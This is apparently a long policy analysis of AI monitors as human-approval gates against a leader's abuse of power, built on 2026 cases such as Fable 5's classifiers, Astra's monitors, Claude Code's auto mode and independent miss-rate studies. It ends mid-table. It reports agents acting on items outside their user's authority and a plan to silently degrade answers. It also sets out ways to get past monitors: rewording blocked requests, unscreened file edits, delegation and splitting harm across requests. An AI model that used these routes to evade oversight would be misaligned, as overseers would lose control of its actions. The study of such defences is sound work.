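
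Abuse of power often has no distinctive topic, as with the request about the legislators' email system. *Owner-Harm* (2026) makes the general point that if an action is harmful for one owner and harmless for another, a classifier that sees only the action can't tell the two cases apart.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) expresses the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text of the request, I is the requester's intent, and C is the context, such as the requester's role and authorisation. The paper's subtitle calls probes "Risk Detectors, Not Context Adjudicators". A probe receives the text, including any claims the requester makes about purpose or authority, but it can't check those claims.

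A gate can supply much of the context itself, from records that the requester doesn't control. To teach the monitor to use that context, a project would need pairs of training examples in which the same wording gets a different label because the context differs. For example, the plan for the commanders could appear once with the rotation already on the personnel office's schedule and once without. Anthropic's variations don't provide such pairs, because they change the wording while preserving the meaning.

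Intent is harder to supply, so the rule should avoid depending on it. An approval rule can cover a whole topic because it only delays honest requests, whereas a weapons filter refuses what it flags and so has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the rule covered every plan to move ten or more commanders, the monitor wouldn't have to judge motive, because the approvers could ask about it. But a wider rule would also give the approvers more to review. They would have 300 genuine cases a month instead of 50 if it covered 3% of the project's requests instead of 0.5%.

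Researchers have trained classifiers on rules unrelated to weapons, with fairly good results on narrow policies. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, generated examples from a written policy and had several AI judges debate each label. Their small classifiers were 79% to 96% accurate on human-curated test sets, though both authors work for the company behind the method. Even on a policy about customers who send the same message three times, the judges disagreed over whether asking about a larger bet and then a smaller one counted as repetition. *Control of the armed forces* would produce many more disputes. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) attributes the remaining disagreements over its own labels mainly to ambiguous policies and cases that need specialist knowledge.

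Training on one set of rules may not help much with another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one benchmark to a classifier's training raised its score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26 but barely changed its scores on two others. A monitor trained on military appointments would probably need new examples to handle cyber operations.

A project could also skip this training and give a general-purpose safety model the rule to read along with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one such model, whose users can revise a policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. For an approval rule, easy revision is also a risk, because the head of the project could change what the monitor flags by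 having someone edit a sentence. Retraining takes longer and involves more people who might object.

The standard used in the jailbreak tests also suits weapons better than abuse of power. Sharma and colleagues assume that building a weapon takes many steps, all of which must succeed. They estimate that their classifiers would make success at a fifty-step process about 100,000 times less likely, even if an attacker got full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. A leader who wants to replace forty commanders may need only one good plan, so a test for an approval monitor should count every covered request it lets through without approval.

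Such a test should also vary who is asking. *PowerBench* (2026) does this for main models. It measures how much they help users who seek to shift power, and whether that depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, or whether the user is a person or an AI agent. For a monitor, the most important variable would be the requester's position. Developers could submit the same transfer plan in the name of a personnel clerk, a general and the head of the project, and check whether the monitor let any of them proceed without the required approvals.

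## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra: screening every request to a restricted model

In June 2026 Anthropic used classifiers like these to control access to its strongest model, which it released under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that pass certain requests to a weaker model. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its own safeguards and limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. Both companies use monitors to decide how much of a frontier model each requester gets, although neither set out to restrain a leader or requires several people to approve anything.

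### What happens when a classifier fires

At launch, Anthropic used Fable 5's classifiers to screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using Fable 5's answers to train a competing model. A help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, explains what happens in the company's own apps:

1. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user didn't write can trigger them.
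2. If a classifier fires, Fable 5 doesn't answer, or stops partway through.
3. A weaker model answers in the same conversation. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, but biology requests now go to Opus 5.
4. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back.
5. Users whose legitimate work keeps triggering the classifiers can report the mistake or apply for vetting.

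Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on the Opus models. Anthropic has also been setting up an access programme for biologists with the US government, and had enrolled its first participants by August. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when a request to Fable 5 from a developer's own software is blocked, the developer gets a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

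Rerouting works for hacking and biology because the greatest danger comes from abilities that only the strongest model has. An approval gate couldn't rely on rerouting, because an older model could probably write something like a plan to reassign forty commanders, which needs good personnel records and some judgement of character. The gate would have to hold the request until the approvers decided, and the same rule would have to apply to every weaker model the project runs.

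Users can also edit a flagged message and try again. This helps an honest biologist, but it would let the head of a project reword a request until the monitor released it. Anthropic has made repeated attempts more expensive. In June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) said developers would not pay for input that a classifier blocked before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such blocks in some categories, including biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A fee wouldn't deter someone spending a government's money, so a gate should treat a reworded version of a held request as the same request.

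The cyber classifiers use the same two-stage screening as Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic tested them on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts, missing 0.7%, but the task is openly about attacking software. On average, the flag came after 27 turns, or steps of the model's work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers were set to block, so the early turns may have been harmless preparation. But in the case of the forty commanders, the early turns could already produce a list of officers to remove.

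Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the new classifier causes more false alarms on routine coding and debugging.

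### Fallback in under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is not a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct flags and because one session can contain dozens of requests. The average also includes many people who never ask about biology or hacking.

People who do ask about them encountered fallbacks and refusals much more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, saw fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. When it counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from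 93% to 56%. Exam questions aren't typical traffic, but a working biologist's requests are probably closer to them than to the average session.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported similar complaints from security professionals, many of whom were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

False alarms from an approval gate would probably fall just as unevenly across departments. A project-wide false-alarm rate of 2% could mean almost none for the finance department and several a day for the personnel office. Whoever runs the gate should measure false alarms separately for each department, because the staff who complain most will also have the best arguments for an exemption.

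Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It also explains why precision is hard. For example, the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

In the same August post, Anthropic announced an improved classifier. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and health professionals can get more help with clinical work. Requests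 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

The 85% fall is in fallbacks rather than mistakes, so a classifier that had only become less sensitive could also produce it. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often.

In an approval gate, the head of the project could use a revision like this to add exceptions for their own requests. To guard against this, the project could run the old and new versions on several months of logged requests and give the approvers every request that only the old version flagged. The list would be long after an 85% cut, but a sample would probably show whether the exceptions favoured one office.

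### Hidden safeguards against rival AI developers

At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards against requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chips. According to the original wording of Anthropic's system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would make answers to these requests less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and users would see no sign of the intervention. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

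Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It added that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. Howard argued that if the aim was to slow AI's improvement of itself, the company with the best model should be the one to agree not to use it for frontier research.

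Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with hidden safeguards and backed down within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. It said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms.

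Hiding blocks from users has a real advantage because they can't easily tell where the boundary is. Someone who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through, so the developer has to block a margin of harmless requests around the harmful ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's warning, which Fortune (2026) reported after the reversal, that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

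Requesters can tell when a gate has held their request for approval, because they have to wait. The gate's rule will therefore have to be broader than if its decisions were hidden, and the approvers will have to read more harmless cases. A project could add a second monitor, with a narrow rule, that only marks requests for later review and doesn't interrupt anyone. Everyone should know that this monitor exists, but only the reviewers need to know which requests it marked.

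The reversal changed what users could see but left the restriction in place. Anthropic alone had chosen the category, written the rule and decided what would happen to flagged requests. The rule served the company's commercial interest as well as its stated concern for safety. Users would have struggled to detect it from the answers. They knew to object because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document and a reader found the passage. Anthropic still screens for frontier AI development, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists similar classifiers for the newer Opus 5.5. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the category entirely.

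Somebody who controlled a government's monitor could use it to secretly degrade the answers their opponents get. Legislators investigating the security services might get slightly worse answers than staff who work for the head of the project, and would probably blame the model. The approvers could look for this by submitting the same request from different accounts and comparing the answers. They would also need to see the full list of what the monitor screens for and what it does in each case, and no one should be able to change either without their consent.

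### Astra's safeguards and access tiers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical". With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. It also runs classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity, and it made the safeguards better at using context from several conversations. Offline checks are meant to detect and disrupt abuse that the other layers didn't stop. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

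A separate monitor checks Astra's own reasoning and actions, and automatically stops any that look unauthorised. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitor covers all external use of Astra with tools and requires significant computing power, but Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the main published figure for misuse. It measures the model's own refusals, which are the first layer of protection, and about one attempt in twelve got past them. OpenAI's two launch posts don't give a miss rate for the classifiers behind that layer or a false-alarm rate for any layer, so outsiders can't use the posts to work out how often the whole system fails.

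OpenAI warns that the system may flag legitimate work and slow, pause or stop it, including long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company may ask the user to review the action before it continues. That is reasonable if the model has gone beyond its instructions, because the user knows what they were. But if the head of the project had asked for the plan to reassign the commanders, they would be reviewing their own plan. An approval gate therefore has to send a paused action to someone other than the person who ordered it.

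Both companies have tiers of access for security work.

| Access | Who gets it | Security work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General users | Routine tasks, with frequent fallback |
| Opus models through the Cyber Verification Program | Vetted defenders | More dual-use work, on a weaker model |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners | Advanced work, with the cyber safeguards lifted |
| Astra, standard version | General users | Defensive tasks such as secure code review |
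| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Defensive work with fewer restrictions |
| Daybreak Red | Approved defenders | Testing exploits and advanced vulnerability research |

Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for defenders. Its Red tier uses GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported at launch that the standard version of Astra blocked exploit creation.

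Accounts differ on whether the Blue tier has cyber guardrails. Axios described it in August as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, while OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work. If OpenAI only adjusts the guardrails, a monitor can still catch a vetted user who does something outside their job, whereas removing them leaves OpenAI relying almost entirely on having chosen the right people.

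### Vetting a user or approving a request

Vetting means checking a person's identity and work once and then giving them more freedom, whereas an approval rule requires someone to review each covered request, whoever makes it.

Vetting users takes much less effort than reviewing flagged requests. If the invented project with 10,000 requests a month had 200 users, vetting them all would take 200 decisions, perhaps repeated every year. At the rates in the original table, its gate would flag 244 requests a month, or 2,928 a year, and three approvers would have to read each one. Vetted users also don't have to wait while a colleague reads their work.

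Checking who sent a request is a good solution when the main danger comes from strangers. A hospital's security team and a gang trying to extort money from the hospital could both ask for the same working exploit, and knowing which of them is asking is usually enough to decide whether to allow it. But the developer needs a reliable way to check who its users are. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

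Vetting fails against the head of the project, who would pass even a perfect identity check. The head may also appoint the people who do the vetting, and could use them to admit loyal staff and exclude critics. Vetting also happens before people make their requests, so it can't catch someone who passes honestly in January and decides in October to postpone an election.

An approval rule meant to constrain a leader must therefore require approval for every request it covers, even from vetted users. The tiers in the table instead give the most trusted users the strongest abilities and the fewest restrictions. Vetting could still help a project decide who may use the system at all and who is fit to approve requests.

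The 2026 arrangements provide evidence about the screening part of such a rule, but not about human approval. Neither company describes a step in which an independent person reads a flagged request and decides whether the stronger model may answer it. A Fable 5 user whose request triggers a classifier can accept the weaker model's answer, reword the request or apply for vetting.

Later review could catch some of what vetting misses. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including traffic from vetted users, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. It then deletes the data in almost all cases, which limits how long customers' information is exposed. But the head's office in the earlier example spread its five requests about the commanders over two months. A 30-day log would lose the first request before the last arrived, so a project worried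 about coups would need to keep its records much longer.

Both companies also adjust their safeguards to the user. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its work on reducing false alarms for Opus 5 and 5.5. In an approval gate, information about the requester's standing should only add flags. If seniority or a long clean record lowered a request's score, the head of the project would get the most lenient monitoring.

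## Claude Code's auto mode: a monitor in place of human approval

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It is closer to an approval gate than Fable 5 or Astra is, because a person used to approve its actions one by one and a monitor now makes most of those decisions. In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, a classifier decides whether each risky action runs. If it repeatedly blocks actions, the user decides instead.

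In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that later versions start in it on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems an organisation depends on). Replacing a country's military commanders is presumably at least as serious, so an AGI project couldn't copy auto mode unchanged. Auto mode is still the best-documented case of a monitor taking over approvals from people.

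### Three tiers and two stages

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that match permission rules the user wrote earlier, unless a rule is so broad that the agent could run any code under it.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked. Anthropic's reasoning is that programmers can review them later in the version history, and that checking each one would slow down routine work.
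3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

At launch the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model working from written instructions. In the first stage it gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material in a second stage, where it is instructed to reason before deciding. It is also instructed to judge what an action would really do. For example, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should evaluate the program.

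Simple text rules run before the classifier, and an agent can easily bypass them by accident. For example, a user can require approval for any command that begins with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that the rule doesn't match if the agent writes the same command with an extra option in the middle. Similarly, a gate that looked for the phrase "transfer of commanders" would let through a plan for "temporary secondments".

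### Who can change the rules

Users and organisations can customise the classifier's instructions on which places to trust, which actions to block, and which exceptions to allow. By default it trusts little beyond the repository the user is working in. More than twenty default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

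Anthropic has since divided the blocking rules into two kinds, and the current guide puts all the rules in a strict order. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent in an approval gate.

| In auto mode | Effect | In an approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the action whatever the user wants | A forbidden request |
| Soft deny | Blocks the action unless something below overrides it | A covered request |
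| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | An entry on the ordinary list |
| Explicit user intent | Clears any remaining soft deny | The approvers' consent |

The two systems differ in the last row. In auto mode, "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. That makes sense for a tool meant to stop an agent from exceeding its user's wishes. Under the same rule, though, the head of an AGI project could clear a block by saying explicitly that the forty commanders must go. A gate therefore has to take consent only from the approvers and treat the requester's instructions as a description of what the requester wants.

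The customisable rules have a similar weakness. An organisation can set central rules that its programmers can't delete, but a programmer can add a personal exception that overrides a central soft deny. According to the guide, organisations should use a separate kind of rule, applied before the classifier, to block anything that must never run. Users can also accidentally remove all the default soft denies, including the rule against unrequested production deployments, by writing a new list without a short placeholder.

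Anthropic made the classifier ignore auto-mode settings stored in the project folder, because anyone able to edit a shared repository could otherwise add exceptions there. However, the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that also guides the agent. Programmers can write "never force push" once and have it apply to both, but one edited file can also mislead both the agent and its monitor. An AGI project would do better to keep the monitor's instructions separately, where the main model's operators can't edit them.

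### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to bypass the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again. If there is no user to ask, the session ends instead.

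This limit stops an agent from trying one variation after another until something passes. It also keeps false alarms from causing much disruption, since most of them require only one retry. But the person who takes over is the user who set the task, and that user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and tell the agent that it may retry one. As with Astra's paused tasks, a gate would have to send the case to the approvers instead, with the earlier attempts attached. The count should also carry over between a requester's sessions, because otherwise the head's office could reset it by starting a new session after the second block.

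Sometimes the classifier returns no usable answer, perhaps because a different safety system refused to process its input. Claude Code then blocks the action, which is the safe default, but doesn't add it to the list of recent blocks. A gate should log these cases too, because the log would hold evidence if a requester found a way to make the monitor fail, and because frequent failures would give the head of the project an excuse to suspend the gate.

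### Withholding the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about those actions so that the agent can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic also removes the results of the actions, such as the text of web pages and files, because attackers can plant instructions in them. A separate probe screens those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

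Anthropic found that also showing the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its actions made it worse at catching overreaching actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to follow and gives the agent more room to frame what it did. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Withholding the results hides some facts the classifier needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. It also can't learn from an earlier command's output that a repository is public. Anthropic has addressed some of these gaps by giving the classifier particular facts directly. For example, the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.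 This seems the right approach for a gate too, since facts from a trusted record don't include the agent's arguments.

The classifier also can't use the agent's reasoning as evidence, because it doesn't see it. If an agent wrote "this will get rid of the officers who would resist" and then made a harmless-looking search, the classifier would allow the search. Anthropic regards monitoring of a model's reasoning as a complement to the classifier, because it could catch that agent, while the classifier could catch one that hides its reasons but takes a forbidden action.

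In an approval gate, the persuasive text may come from the requester. The head of the project could write that the ministry has already agreed to the rotation, and the gate can't withhold the request from its monitor. The gate can label such claims as unverified and give the monitor the ministry's records. It could also run a second check on the main model's actions without the request. Anthropic rejected that option because it blocked too much legitimate work, but in a gate a flag only sends the work to the approvers, who can let it continue.

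When Claude Code delegates part of a task to another agent, its instruction takes the place of a user's message, so whatever the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the task is delegated, while the instruction is still recognisable as the first agent's choice, and again when the work comes back. A gate would similarly have to trace where requests came from if the head's office passed them through junior staff or other AI systems.

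### The March 2026 tests and misjudged consent

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One contained 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. Another contained 52 overreaching actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 data leaks that Anthropic generated artificially, disguising many of them.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
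|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40. It also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged, and these make up roughly six in ten of the real overreaching actions that the two stages together missed.

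Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three because the actions were real and nobody had designed them to be caught. But the monitor missed only about nine of 52 actions, a sample small enough to be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreaching actions that somebody noticed, and those that nobody noticed may well be harder to catch.

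In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push, a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. The user might have said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) without mentioning force-pushing, or might have approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

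An approval rule would have the same problem whenever the monitor had to decide whether the approvers had already agreed to something. Suppose they approve the transfer of five named commanders who are due to retire in March. In May, the head of the project asks for a plan covering forty commanders and describes it as the next phase of the rotation the approvers accepted. The monitor could recognise this as a plan to replace much of the army's leadership and still release it, because a real approval is on file and looks relevant. It would be even easier to claim that a general resolution to "modernise the officer corps" covered the plan.

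A better-trained monitor might make this mistake less often, but a project can avoid most such mistakes by using ordinary software to check for consent. The approvers could sign a record that lists the exact request, the officers it covers and the date on which consent expires, and the software could compare each new request with that record. It would find the five names in the record but not the other thirty-five. The monitor would then only have to judge whether a request needs several people's approval.

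### People against the classifier

Anthropic's August study of paid testers allows a direct comparison of the classifier with people, because both faced the same dangerous commands. The testers knew the research vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in how they handled permission prompts. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
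|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Overall, the testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%, but the two shared many of their mistakes. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. A tired reviewer who checked everything the classifier allowed would therefore have caught only six of its 116 misses.

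The comparison measures only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often either side refused harmless commands in these sessions. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that the classifier wasn't blocking everything, although that rate was measured on different work and an earlier version.

The testers' decline during a session is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue, and everyday use also suggests it. In March Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work. Plans come up less often than commands and make it easier to see what the agent intends to do.

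That contrast should influence what a gate shows its approvers. Three people who receive the whole plan for the commanders once are more likely to study it than three people asked to approve each search of a personnel file and each draft letter. A project could also use the vendor's method, occasionally sending its approvers an invented request that they ought to refuse and recording how many notice. This would show whether the approvers were still paying attention, which can't be judged from their approval rate alone.

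Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more demanding test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall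 miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure also includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was general.

In another outside test, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the monitor, since only about one attack in a thousand succeeded against the same models without it.

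Anthropic published all these results about its own product, mostly in posts that encourage people to use it. It hired or worked with outsiders for several of the tests, but it chose which figures to release.

### Actions that never reach the classifier

The first independent evaluation found a much higher miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that were clear about the goal but vague about its limits, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The requests covered four kinds of task, which were deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting faulty services and removing stored files. Within each kind, the researchers varied how specific the wording was, how many items it could apply to, and whether mistakes would affect a shared system. They decided in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to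 touch, and placed similar items belonging to other people beside those.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in auto mode in isolated test environments. It took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected items outside the user's authority. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
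| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, never judged | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The second row results from the tiers. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files as ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for removing an item, it often opened the list and deleted the entry. Auto mode treated this as a routine edit, so the classifier never received it. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent wasn't trying to evade anything and had used the tool it had.

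These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses (44%), but for a smaller share of the gap between Anthropic's 17% miss rate and this 81%. If the classifier had judged the edits about as well as everything else, the overall miss rate would still have been around 70%. Even if it had blocked all 51, the rate would have been 45%.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. Ji and colleagues designed theirs to be on the boundary of what the user had authorised, and they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. They also ran each request only once, with one model, and used another Claude model to judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The results date from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier against Apollo's attacks.

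Boundary cases matter more for an approval rule than for ordinary programming. Few of a programmer's requests come close to a limit, but someone trying to get round a rule will look for its limits deliberately. The classifier also did worst when a request named a single target, missing 94% of the unsafe actions, compared with 78% when the request covered a wide range. The mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Still, a monitor that reacted mainly to the size of an action would flag a request to replace forty commanders at once but let through forty separate requests to replace one.

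The unchecked edits have a close parallel in government. Suppose a project's monitor screens every order the main model sends but not its changes to internal records, because staff can review those later. If the army's personnel system treats the roster as authoritative, the main model could reassign a commander by changing one line in it, without sending an order for the monitor to read. Before a project exempts any kind of action from screening, it should work out everything someone could accomplish with that kind of action alone.

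### Judging an action by its effects

Some of the classifier's misses may be unavoidable for any monitor that reads only the text of a command. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a command that removes old build files. The same command can delete temporary files in one project folder and source code in another, because what it deletes depends on a script in the folder.

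Their alternative, called Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's working environment before the agent receives any result. Caper records what the command changed, which protected files it opened and whether it tried to use the network. A language model then compares this record with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the previous state.

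Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier, the figure fell to 6.9%. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a different company's model as the agent, so these aren't results for Anthropic's own classifier. They also built both Caper and this set of tasks, which suits Caper particularly well. On a broader set that another team designed, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

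The results on the safe twins show why stricter instructions wouldn't have been enough. When Wu and colleagues gave their own approving model the full conversation but no record of effects, it reduced harm to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the record, harm fell to 7.8% and the model blocked only 1% of the safe twins.

A gate could apply this to the plan for the commanders by letting the main model finish the plan and withholding it while the monitor reads it. But the draft would be dangerous, so the gate would have to keep it from the requester and destroy it if the approvers refused. The method also works only while effects stay inside the sealed environment, where software can reverse changes such as a deleted file. Software can't reverse a transfer order once a garrison has obeyed it.

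Wu and colleagues did not test the system against anyone trying to beat it. They point out that an attacker could delay the harm until after the check, or divide it among several commands that each look harmless. The head's office divided its work on the commanders in this way, over five requests. So a gate that checks effects would still need a record of the same people's earlier requests.

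## The Pentagon contracts: who may change the filters

In auto mode, users can edit many of the rules the classifier uses to check their work. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued with several AI companies over a similar power. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed in January that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". The companies then had to settle how much control they would keep over their filters when the military used their models for secret work.

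No published term of these contracts requires several people to approve a request. The contracts are still relevant to an approval gate because the user is a government and someone else owns the monitor.

### What OpenAI's contract says and what OpenAI says about it

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal the company reached on 27 February. The post quotes some clauses of the contract, including two that OpenAI and the Pentagon added on 2 March. Readers have only OpenAI's description of the rest.

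| Subject | Contract text that OpenAI quotes | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
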